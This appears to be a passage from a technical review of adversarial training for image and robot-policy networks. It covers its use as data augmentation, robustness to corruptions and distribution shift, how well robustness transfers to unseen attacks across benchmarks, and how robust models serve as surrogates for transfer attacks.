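|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-C, corruption error (lower is better) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

AdvProp gained 0.7 points on ImageNet, 6.5 on ImageNet-C, 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet. The ImageNet-C gain is a reduction in corruption error, which compares a network's mistakes with those of AlexNet, an older network that scores 100. The gains were much larger on unusual images than on ordinary ones, as one would hope from extra training data of this kind.

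The middle column shows that B7 got 0.6 of the 0.7 points on clean images with shared batch normalisation layers, so the separate layers mattered mainly for the harder collections. Xie and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts failed because they used weaker networks and a budget of 16, whereas AdvProp used at most 4 in these tests. On ResNets, an older family of networks, shared layers lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points even at a budget of 4, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. The separate layers seem to matter most when the network is small or of an older design.

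The reason they work is also less clear than it was in 2019. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites later work suggesting that the separate rescaling parameters in those layers matter more than the separate means and variances.

### The cost, and Fast AdvProp

With five PGD steps, AdvProp takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training. Each image requires five passes through the network to build the adversarial copy, one to train on the copy and one to train on the original. In general, for $K$ steps and $N$ images, one round of training takes $(K+2)N$ passes instead of $N$.

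Mei and colleagues tested AdvProp on ResNet-50 with no more computation than ordinary training uses. With its full computation, AdvProp raised clean accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. When they cut training from 105 epochs to 15 to match ordinary training's computation, accuracy dropped to 66.8%. A one-step version shortened to 35 epochs reached 73.9%, still below ordinary training. This is a harsh test, since a network that sees each image only 15 times has had little chance to learn. Their comparison does not include the opposite test, which would give ordinary training seven times the computation or spend that computation on a larger network. Even so, AdvProp's full gains come from adversarial examples combined with much more computation, so they can't all be credited to the examples.

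Reducing the attack from five PGD steps to one hurt performance very little. With one step and full-length training, which took three times the normal compute, ResNet-50 reached 77.5% accuracy on clean images, higher than with five steps. Its corruption error on ImageNet-C was somewhat worse, at 54.3 compared with 52.0.

Fast AdvProp reduces the work further by turning only a fifth of each batch into adversarial examples, using a single attack step, and training on the rest unchanged. It also saves work on the attack itself. It adds random noise to the chosen images, runs them through the network, and uses that one run to compute both the gradient for the pixels, which the attack needs, and the gradient for the weights, which it adds to the training update. One round of training then takes about 1.2 times the normal computation, and the method uses fewer rounds to compensate.

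Fast AdvProp provides the fairest evidence on ImageNet that adversarial examples are useful as data augmentation, because it takes the same amount of computation as ordinary training. It improved ResNet-50 by 0.3 points on ImageNet, 2.1 on ImageNet-C, 0.5 on Stylized-ImageNet and 1.9 on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. These gains are small, especially on clean images.

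### Blur, fog and other corruptions

AdvProp's results on ImageNet-C seem to contradict a study that appeared soon afterwards. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested other researchers' published adversarially trained networks on the same corruptions. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a ResNet-152. Fog and reduced contrast caused some of the worst losses.

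Random noise did much better than adversarial examples here, though it is a poor substitute for them when the aim is to resist an attacker. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of clean images and images with strong Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. Noise is one of the corruptions in that test, but accuracy on the other kinds also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

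Rusak and colleagues then combined the two ideas as adversarial noise training. A second network learns which distribution of random noise fools the classifier most, and the classifier trains on noise drawn from it. The second network controls only the distribution, so the noise added to each pixel is still random. In the simplest version, accuracy on corruptions other than noise was 47.7%, 0.6 points higher than with well-tuned Gaussian noise, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

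Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, explain most of the disagreement. Earlier studies had tested networks built as defences, with whatever budget the defence used. Kireev and colleagues varied the budget. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training reached about 74.6% accuracy. Adversarial training with the standard budget of 8 gave 73.8%, and with a budget of 1 it gave 82.7%. Measuring the budget by the $\ell_2$ norm gave a slightly better result, 83.4%.

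So Rusak and colleagues were right about the networks they tested, and Kireev and colleagues were right that a different budget changes the result. As the budget grows, the network becomes less sensitive to changes in the image, which helps with corruptions. But it also gets worse at recognising clean images, and a network that misclassifies a clear photograph will seldom do better with a blurred one. In another test by Rusak and colleagues, their adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary one, and its accuracy fell more on clean images than on corrupted ones. With a budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by under two points on clean images and rose by about eight on corrupted ones.

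On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even the best budget raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%, so the large gain on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to full-sized photographs. In the comparison by Kireev and colleagues, adversarial training and noise training both did worse than ordinary training on images with fog or reduced contrast.

Such tiny perturbations help even though the corruptions are more than ten times as large, which is surprising. Kireev and colleagues suggest an explanation by comparing adversarial training with training on noise. In an image with $d$ pixel values, Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ almost always has a total length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ has a length of about 2.8. Training on such noise covers a thin shell at that distance from each image, but not the space inside it.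 When every training image was noisy, the network had its lowest loss at almost exactly the noise level it had trained on, and did worse on cleaner images. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 covers a far smaller region, but it lowers the worst loss anywhere in that region, and the benefit seems to extend well beyond it.

Noise training works better when half of each batch is left clean. This change raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 80.5% to 85.0%, higher than adversarial training achieved, though noise again appeared in both training and test. But adversarial training improved average accuracy on all four groups of corruptions, while noise training lowered it on weather and digital corruptions.

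### Unseen domains

Some differences between training and use are too large to count as corruptions. A network may train on photographs from one city and work in another, or train on printed digits and then have to read house numbers. Kireev and colleagues mention a method for such cases that Volpi and colleagues proposed in 2018. It makes adversarial images without a fixed perturbation budget and charges a price for distance instead:

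$$\max_{x'}\; L(\theta, x', y) - \gamma\, c(x, x')$$

The new image $x'$ should have a high loss, and $c(x, x')$ measures how far it has moved from the original $x$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Volpi and colleagues measured the distance in the network's last layer, where two images are close if the network represents them in a similar way, even if many of their pixels differ. The method can therefore make large visible changes as long as the image still resembles its class to the network. The developer adds these images to the training set, trains further, and repeats. The method is attractive because it needs no data from the new domain, but without such data nobody can be sure that the generated images resemble what the model will later encounter.

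Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent test with real changes of domain in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. They trained two networks on recordings that people made by pointing a microphone at one bird, then tested them on continuous recordings from fixed devices in seven places, with wind, insects and several species calling at once. Both networks take a spectrogram as input, which shows how sound energy is spread over frequency and time. One was ConvNeXt, a standard image network, and the other was AudioProtoPNet, which compares each sound with learned examples of each species.

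The training loss combined the ordinary loss on clean recordings with a penalty for giving different answers to a clean recording and its perturbed copy, much as in virtual adversarial training. A one-step attack made the perturbed copies. Training also perturbed the network's weights in the direction that raised the loss, so that the result would not depend on very exact weight values.

Heinrich and colleagues scored the networks by mean average precision, which is 1 when a network ranks every recording containing a species above every recording without it. The average score over the seven test sets rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. AudioProtoPNet's score rose most on a particularly noisy set from Peru, from 0.25 to 0.32, and did not rise on two other sets. A second version of the attack, designed to change the network's internal representation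 instead of its output, helped less.

These results support the augmentation claim well, because the baseline already included standard audio augmentations and the shift was natural. The gains also tended to be larger on test recordings that differed more from the training ones. The rank correlation was 0.75 for the second version of the attack and 0.43 for the more successful version, but with only seven test sets, neither figure is strong evidence.

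The study's baseline lacked both the adversarial recordings and the weight perturbation, so either could have produced the gain. The adversarial training also used more computation, and Heinrich and colleagues did not give the baseline the same amount.

The networks became better at identifying birds but remained easy to attack. Heinrich and colleagues trained them on recordings altered by a one-step attack with a perturbation budget of 0.1, yet a ten-step attack with half that budget destroyed almost all of their performance. The one-step attack had been far too weak to produce a real defence. At least in this case, better accuracy on natural data did not depend on making the networks robust first.

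### A theory based on flat minima

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) offer an explanation of why small, artificial changes to training inputs can help with large, natural ones. Their explanation covers augmentation in general. A trained network sits at a minimum of the loss. The minimum is sharp if the loss rises quickly when the weights change slightly, and flat if the loss stays low. Networks at flat minima often do better on new data.

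The argument has three steps. Yoo and Yoon first show that a small change to the input can have the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights:

$$f(x+\delta;\,\theta) = f(x;\,\theta+\Delta)$$

If the loss is low for every input in a small ball around each training example, it must then also be low for every set of weights in some ball around the trained ones. The second theorem draws the consequence. Suppose an augmentation can produce any image within some radius of the original. Then the sharpest minimum that fits the augmented data perfectly is at least as flat as the sharpest one that fits the original data. The third theorem turns flatness into a bound on the error in a new domain $T$:

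$$\text{error on } T \;<\; \text{error on augmented data} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Div}(D,T) \;+\; \text{a complexity term}$$

$\mathrm{Div}(D,T)$ measures how different the training distribution $D$ is from $T$. According to Yoo and Yoon, the complexity term shrinks as the augmentation covers a wider ball.

Adversarial training fits the first step well because it trains on the worst point in the ball, whereas random augmentation can only sample points from the ball. The theory would also help explain the bird-sound results, since perturbing the weights during training is a direct way to find a flat minimum.

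But the bound is more helpful for mild shifts than for large ones, such as a move from recordings of one bird on one microphone to a noisy forest. Augmenting the training images cannot change $\mathrm{Div}(D,T)$, and if the two distributions barely overlap, half of this term is already close to 1, which is an error rate of 100%. The bound is then true but gives no useful limit on the error.

Yoo and Yoon's main experiments use five ordinary augmentations and no adversarial examples, so they test the theory only indirectly. On CIFAR-100, AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image, often produces images close to the original, and it lowered the corruption error from 59.1 to 42.6. StyleAug, which changes an image's style, never produces images that close, and it raised the error to 70.9. Both results fit the theory, but the PixMix result fits less well. Only about 0.1% of PixMix's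 images were within a distance of 0.5 of the original, compared with 10% for AugMix, yet its corruption error was the lowest, at 35.1. StyleAug also did best on PACS, a test of transfer between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Coverage near the original image may help, but it cannot be the whole explanation, and it may not be the main one for changes of artistic style.

### Ordinary augmentation and more data

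Adversarial augmentation can add to the gains from good ordinary augmentation, but it does not generally beat it. Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp with AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of rotations, colour changes and similar operations. Over a basic training recipe, AutoAugment improved B7's ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points, AdvProp by 0.9, and the two together by 1.2. For the five smallest networks, AutoAugment was better than AdvProp at the one attack strength in this comparison, and it took a fraction of the compute.

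Adversarial training compares less favourably on corrupted images. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, the strongest version of AugMix reached 88.6% accuracy on corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and 59.3% on those from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while standard adversarial training reached at most 83.4% and 48.4%. AugMix also kept more accuracy on clean images. Adding a variant of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal layers as well as its input raised the AugMix figures to 89.6% and 61.1%, but lowered clean accuracy on the ImageNet subset by 1.3 points. An advantage of adversarial training is that it requires no guess about how images will be corrupted. Ordinary augmentations sometimes resemble the test corruptions, and Rusak and colleagues point out that one of AugMix's operations looks much like JPEG compression.

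A method that needs less computation had similarly mixed results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, trained a separate network once, in advance, to produce adversarial perturbations, then used it like any other augmentation. On CIFAR-10 this gave 92.3% clean accuracy, compared with 91.1% without augmentation and 92.6% with RandAugment, a simplified relative of AutoAugment. On distorted CIFAR-10 images it scored 64.2%, compared with 67.1% for AugMix. It beat AugMix on distorted CIFAR-100 images, but on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it was worse than no augmentation on both clean and distorted images. Its large advantage was in resisting attacks, which is a separate goal from improving accuracy or handling natural variation.

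Adversarial training compares less favourably with using more data. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet networks in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. Their results for the largest ConvNeXt, an image network from 2022, allow a direct comparison between adversarial training and pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images.

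| Test set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Pre-training on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.3 | 78.1 | 86.6 |
| ObjectNet (odd backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) | 27.1 | 17.7 | 30.6 |
| ImageNet-V (difficult viewpoints) | 22.0 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 41.3 | 14.1 | 59.8 |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 55.4 | 40.7 | 63.7 |
| ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) | 53.5 | 59.4 | 64.2 |
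| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.1 | 45.1 | 49.9 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 23.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 |

Higher is better, and all figures are percentages except those for ImageNet-C, which are 100 minus the corruption error. Adversarial training improved results on drawings, art and altered textures. Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and on the coarse structure of an image, which would explain these gains, since a cartoon dog has the outline of a dog but not the fur. Adversarial training worsened results on everything else, including a large loss of 27 points on hard photographs. Pre-training improved all eight results and beat adversarial training on seven of them.

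Liu and colleagues trained these networks as defences, on adversarial images alone, so their results are not quite a fair test of adversarial examples as augmentation. They used a perturbation budget of 4, the same as in AdvProp's main results, where B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7 points. Keeping clean images in training evidently makes a large difference. Building a network to resist attacks does not necessarily make it better at handling natural variation.

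In 2019, AdvProp brought EfficientNet-B8 to 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet, ahead of a network that had trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images and had more than nine times as many parameters. The two networks had different designs, though, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the adversarial examples from that of a better architecture. Four years later, the largest ConvNeXt in ARES-Bench came within 1.2 points of B8 with ordinary training and passed it with pre-training, so Goodfellow's word "temporarily" describes AdvProp's gain fairly well too.

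The evidence is thinner for large language models and for multimodal models, which also take in images. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) presents adversarial training as a way to improve performance on shifted data and describes its use in both kinds of model as growing. Its main example for language is FreeLB, a 2019 method that perturbs the numbers representing each word and improved generalisation in most tested cases. For multimodal models, the survey describes adding noise and blur to images and rewriting questions with extra conjunctions and negations. These changes don't require searching for the model's weak points, so they are closer to ordinary augmentation. Neither example compares adversarial perturbations with more pre-training data, which worked clearly better than adversarial training on images.

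## Whether robustness carries over to other attacks on a model's inputs

The simplest test of the stepping-stone claim changes only the attack method. The attacker still wants a wrong answer and controls only the input, but now warps the image, recolours it or covers part of it. Adversarial training did clearly worse than training on more data when inputs varied naturally. It does better against unseen attacks, though how much better depends on how closely they resemble the attack used in training.

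### What one norm guarantees about another

Robustness to one attack is certain to carry over to some others. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) describes an attacker by the set of altered images that the attacker may submit for each original. If the training attacker's set includes everything in the real attacker's set, the worst loss under the real attack cannot be higher than under the training attack. For example, a model that resists changes of up to 8 to each pixel value also resists changes of up to 4. The paper calls the real attacker "unforeseen" when that attacker's set contains all of the training attacker's set and other images as well.

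The usual norms provide very little of this free protection. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the allowed images fill a box around the original. For a change $\delta$ to $d$ numbers, the two main norms are related by

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

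The largest Euclidean ball that fits inside the box has a radius of 0.031, because a slightly longer change made entirely to one number would fall outside the box. The corners of the box, where every number has moved by the full budget, are 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.74, from the original. A network that resists every change in the box therefore resists some changes of length 1.74 but may fail on others of length 0.04.

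The usual $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker who spreads a change of that length evenly over 250 of the image's 3,072 numbers is outside the $\ell_\infty$ box. Conversely, resistance to every $\ell_2$ change of up to 0.5 guarantees resistance to $\ell_\infty$ changes of only up to about 2.3/255. The gap grows with the size of the image. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the corners of the box are 388 times as far from the original image as the nearest points on its faces.

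Rotations and patches fall almost entirely outside the box. When a dark object on a light background is rotated slightly, the pixels along its edge can change by nearly the whole scale, about 30 times the budget. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels changes 75 numbers by up to 1 each, which gives the change a length of up to 8.7, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The box includes some recolouring, such as making a whole picture redder by 8 out of 255, but not by 20.

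The guarantee also holds only near the kind of images the network was trained to recognise. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, attacked networks with altered versions of images that belonged to none of their classes, as a handwritten digit would for a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Against defended networks, these attacks produced the attacker's chosen label up to four times as often as attacks that started from ordinary test images. Adding a small number of such altered images to adversarial training helped, even against kinds of image that had not been added.

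A network could still resist an attack from outside the box if adversarial training had taught it to rely on better features. That did not happen in one case, the trial with MNIST backgrounds.

### Tests with attacks left out of training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, ran the first large test, called ImageNet-UA. It has six attacks that developers are supposed to leave out of training: $\ell_1$ changes, elastic warping, changes to an image's compressed JPEG form, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker adjusts the fog and snow to fool the network rather than adding them at random.

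Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using these six attacks and the usual $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ ones. They tested each network against each attack at six strengths and compared its accuracy with the best that training against that attack could achieve. A score of 100 means that a network did as well as the best networks trained against the attack. The results for $\ell_\infty$ training were as follows.

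| $\ell_\infty$ budget in training (out of 255) | Clean accuracy | Score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Average score against the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a budget of 4 tripled the score against unseen attacks and reduced clean accuracy by less than three points, which supports the claim that adversarial training is a step towards wider machine-learning security. As the budget rose beyond 8, the networks at first kept improving against the attack they were trained on but got worse against the unseen ones. The network trained with a budget of 16 scored best against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so testing with those alone would have missed the decline.

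Training on $\ell_2$ changes worked better, with an average score of up to 50.7 and a clean accuracy of 76.8%. It helped against elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise, even though these look nothing like $\ell_2$ changes. It didn't help much against fog.

More data and ordinary augmentation helped less than adversarial training here, whereas they helped more with natural variation. Pre-training on about a billion images raised one large network's score from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy, but even the model given the weakest adversarial training in the study scored 27.1.

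An average can hide a complete failure against one attack, and an attacker needs only one that works. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The nine were three attacks bounded by different norms, recolouring, two kinds of warping, two JPEG attacks and one based on perceptual distance. None of the networks had trained on all nine. As in ImageNet-UA, the score for each attack is the network's accuracy as a percentage of a specialist's.

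The best average score was 67.8. The best worst-case score, a network's lowest score over all 180 combinations, was 3.3. If a specialist kept 50% accuracy under some attack, a network with a score of 3.3 would keep less than 2%, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The minimum over 180 tests is a harsh measure, but a fair one if the attacker can choose freely among them.

Warping attacks were the hardest to resist. The best of the 16 networks scored 38.5 against elastic warping and 50.4 against StAdv, an attack that moves each pixel by a small, carefully chosen distance. This is roughly what we would expect from the geometry, since moving pixels can change their values far beyond the usual limits on perturbation size.

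The network with the second-best average score, 65.4, had trained only on $\ell_2$ changes, with a million synthetic images as extra data. The winner scored slightly higher, 67.8, after training on three norms, also with extra data. In separate experiments, extra data improved the average score but hardly affected the worst case. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the networks became more vulnerable to elastic warping.

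Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, looked for a general pattern in 706 robust networks. They changed the usual test in two ways. In one, they applied the training attack to images from 23 data shifts, such as fog, blur, drawings and photographs from other collections. In the other, they used the ordinary test images with six unseen attacks: a larger budget in the same norm, a different norm, recolouring, StAdv, and two perceptual attacks called PPGD and LPA.

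On CIFAR-10, networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks lost an average of 18 points of robust accuracy under data shifts and another 18 under unseen attacks. On ImageNet, they lost 27 points under data shifts and 22 under unseen attacks.

For each shift, Li and colleagues then fitted a straight line to predict a network's robust accuracy under the shift from its robust accuracy in the ordinary test. For most data shifts, the line explained over 90% of the variation between networks. For a larger budget or a different norm, it explained more than 70%, and the relation with recolouring was also strong. For StAdv and LPA on CIFAR-10, it explained almost nothing, so a network's robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes barely helped to predict its robustness to warping.

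A correlation can be strong even when little of the robustness carries over, because the fitted line can be nearly flat. On ImageNet, a gain of 10 points in the ordinary test went with a gain of about 1 point in fog. Among the CIFAR-10 networks in the main comparison, the best had a robust accuracy of 70.7% in the ordinary test and the weakest 43.3%, a difference of 27 points. The difference between these two networks was 19 points under data shifts and 11 under unseen attacks.

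Li and colleagues also extended the lines to a hypothetical network with perfect robustness in the ordinary test. Its robust accuracy would be 66% under data shifts on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet, and 52% against unseen attacks on both datasets. These figures are rough, because no real network is close to 100% and the line fits the results for some attacks very poorly. They suggest that better scores on the standard benchmark would not be enough to make networks robust to data shifts and unseen attacks.

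A few networks did much better than the trend. One from 2020 was 70th in the ordinary test but third overall, because it kept 46.2% accuracy against unseen attacks, compared with 35.8% for the network in first place. It may have learned something more general, or the six attacks may be poorly suited to breaking it. An adaptive attack would be needed to tell which.

The two benchmarks gave somewhat different results for network size. In MultiRobustBench's experiments, smaller ResNets generally did better than larger ones against the whole set of attacks. Li and colleagues found that larger networks resisted unseen attacks better, but by much less than expected from their gains in the ordinary test. Either way, making a network larger mostly improves its robustness to the attack used in training.

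### A bound based on feature variation

The 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues offers a partial explanation of when robustness carries over. They split a network into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier $g$, which turns those numbers into scores for the labels. The variation of $h$ is the distance between the two most different sets of features that an attacker can produce from one image, averaged over images:

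$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\max_{u,\,v\,\in\,N(x)} \left\lVert h(u)-h(v)\right\rVert_2\right]$$

Here $N(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may submit, and $u$ and $v$ are any two of them. Let $S$ be the attack in training and $T$ a stronger one in use. The main theorem limits how much worse the loss $L$ can be under $T$:

$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The constant $\sigma$ is the fastest rate at which the classifier's scores can change with the features, and $\rho$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the scores. The classifier receives only the features, so an attack that barely moves them can barely raise the loss. With $\rho = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and a variation of 0.1, the loss rises by at most 0.2.

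The developer cannot measure $V(h,T)$, because it depends on an attack they have not seen. They can measure only $V(h,S)$, so the bound is useful in training only if a small variation under $S$ ensures a small one under $T$. Ordinary training does not meet this condition. Its $S$ contains only the original image, so the variation under $S$ is zero for every network and puts no limit on the variation under $T$.

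Robustness carries over between norms if the feature extractor is linear and doesn't stretch some directions enormously more than others. Each unit of change in the image then moves the features by at least a certain amount and at most some multiple of it. So if the features move little under attacks bounded in one norm, that limits how far they can move under attacks bounded in another.

Dai and colleagues measured variation in real networks, which are not linear, using 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks for each of two training norms. In each comparison between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, or between smaller and larger budgets, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the plotted points. This fits the strong correlations between norms in OODRobustBench. The theorem for linear extractors does not cover warping, where the correlation was close to zero.

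Dai and colleagues warn that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly. They used the bound mainly to improve training by adding the variation under the training attack to the loss as a penalty. With $\ell_2$ training on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4% when the attacker could choose between the training attack and StAdv. Clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

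The trade-off was worse with $\ell_\infty$ training. Accuracy in the same kind of test rose from 4.4% to 18.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. Robustness to the training attack hardly changed in either case, so a developer who measured only clean accuracy and standard robustness would see no reason to add the penalty.

### Training on several attacks or on a perceptual distance

A more direct remedy is to train on more kinds of attack. For every image, the developer can generate one adversarial example of each kind and minimise either the average loss or the largest. The average suits a developer who expects a mixture of attacks, and the largest suits one who expects the attacker to pick the most effective method each time. Both require a separate search for each attack, so computation grows with the number of attacks.

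In ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues trained jointly on $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. This took twice the computation of $\ell_2$ training and raised the best average score from 50.7 to 50.9.

Perceptual training replaces the list with a measure of distance that matches human judgements of similarity more closely than a norm does. The measure compares two images by their internal representations in a neural network. The trainer then searches within a set perceptual distance of the original for the image that gives the model the highest loss. Li and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and found the following accuracies.

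| Attack in training | Clean images | Standard $\ell_\infty$ attack | Larger budget and other norm | StAdv, recolouring and two perceptual attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.4% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% |
| StAdv only | 86.2% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 25.0% |
| Four attacks, largest loss | 84.0% | 25.6% | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| Perceptual | 71.6% | 28.6% | 33.1% | 48.4% |
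| Perceptual, with variation penalty | 72.5% | 29.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% |

The first network is a ResNet-18 and the others are larger ResNet-50s, so small differences in the table mean little. But training only on StAdv warps left the network with almost no robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes, so robustness fails to carry over in either direction.

Training on four attacks ($\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, StAdv and recolouring) helped surprisingly little, given that most of the "unseen" attacks in the last two columns were of types these networks had trained on. With the average loss, accuracy over all six test attacks was 30.5%, compared with 27.9% for $\ell_\infty$ training alone, and accuracy against the standard $\ell_\infty$ attack was 9.5 points lower.

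Perceptual training gained far more, with 43.3% over the six attacks, or 47.8% with the variation penalty. It lowered clean accuracy by about 12 points and accuracy against the standard $\ell_\infty$ attack by 21 points. Two of the test attacks are perceptual, which inflates the result. Dai and colleagues also point out that the perceptual attack is stronger than the others and already covers much of what they can do. Much of the gain may therefore come from training on a bigger set of images, which would make it closer to guaranteed carry-over than to a new ability.

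Perceptual training is still a large improvement for a defender whose attackers can choose their method. In Dai and colleagues' tests, an $\ell_\infty$-trained network kept only 4.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose between $\ell_\infty$ changes and StAdv. A perceptually trained network kept 27.8%, even though the attacker could also choose $\ell_2$ changes or recolouring. But it misclassified 28% of ordinary images, which would rule it out for most uses unless attacks were very common.

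### Moving a defence between robot tasks

A defence might also carry over to a new task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* on robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into the robot's movements. An attacker can make such a robot fail by placing a specially designed patch in the camera's view.

Zhang and colleagues used four suites of simulated tasks, each with its own policy. They adversarially trained the policy for one suite, Spatial, and recorded how much each weight in its image-processing part changed. They then added those changes to the policies for two other suites, Goal and Long, without adversarial training on the new tasks.

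With patches in both camera views, the success rate rose from 22.2% to 87.2% on Goal and from 10.0% to 68.6% on Long. Success without an attack fell by three or four percentage points. Averaging the changes from two source suites, then scaling up the result because averaging had shrunk it, gave 95.4% on Goal and 79.4% on Long. Adversarial training on the target tasks themselves was only somewhat better, at 96.2% and 85.2%.

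These tests changed the tasks but not the type of attack, and they used patches designed against the original, undefended policies. When Zhang and colleagues designed new patches against the defended policies, task success with the changes from Spatial alone dropped to 72.6% on Goal and 34.6% on Long, and with the combined version to 81.2% and 46.6%. These are still large gains over no defence.

A different type of patch attack removed nearly all of the benefit. On an older robot model, the combined changes raised success under the original attack from zero to 59.2% on Goal and 27.4% on Long, but success under the second attack was 2.0% and 0.8%. Changes borrowed from another defence, from the same earlier paper as the second attack, gave 71.8% and 43.2% under that attack and also worked against the original one. Which attacks the borrowed weights protected against depended on the source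 policy's training.

The method also worked on a physical robot arm, though less well. Over four tasks with 100 trials per condition, printed patches cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3%, and the borrowed defence raised it to 45.8%. The method needs policies that share a design and starting weights, so it could not protect an unrelated robot.

These results resemble those in OODRobustBench, where robustness to a given attack mostly held when the images changed but often did not when the attack changed. A company that trains many policies from one base model could save a lot of computation by reusing a defence, but successful reuse is weak evidence for wider security.

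### Robust models as a source of attacks

Adversarial training can also make a model more useful for attacking other models. An attacker who cannot inspect a target can build adversarial examples on a substitute and hope they also fool the target. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 image networks and compared some of them with ordinary versions as substitutes. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.1% accuracy when the examples came from ordinary networks, but only 13.2% when they came from other adversarially trained networks. Ordinary targets kept 32.9% and 26.6%, respectively.

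These tests used a budget of 16/255, which is large enough to exaggerate the effect. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a perturbation this large may simply damage the image, so that many networks fail for no shared reason. They repeated the comparison at 4/255, using only images that every network classified correctly before the attack.

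The effect was smaller but remained. Examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, while examples from three other adversarially trained networks, all with different designs, fooled it about 7% of the time. A direct attack with full access fooled it 32.2% of the time, whereas the same kind of attack fooled an undefended network every time. Because the robust network resembled other robust networks, an attacker without access to it could succeed about a fifth as often as one with full access.

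Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in systems that answer questions about images. They kept the language model fixed and changed only the visual encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers. Adversarial examples made against an ordinary encoder worked on a robust one at most 0.6% of the time. Examples made against one robust encoder worked on another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with about 13% for direct attacks, so for some pairs a transferred attack worked nearly as well as a direct one.

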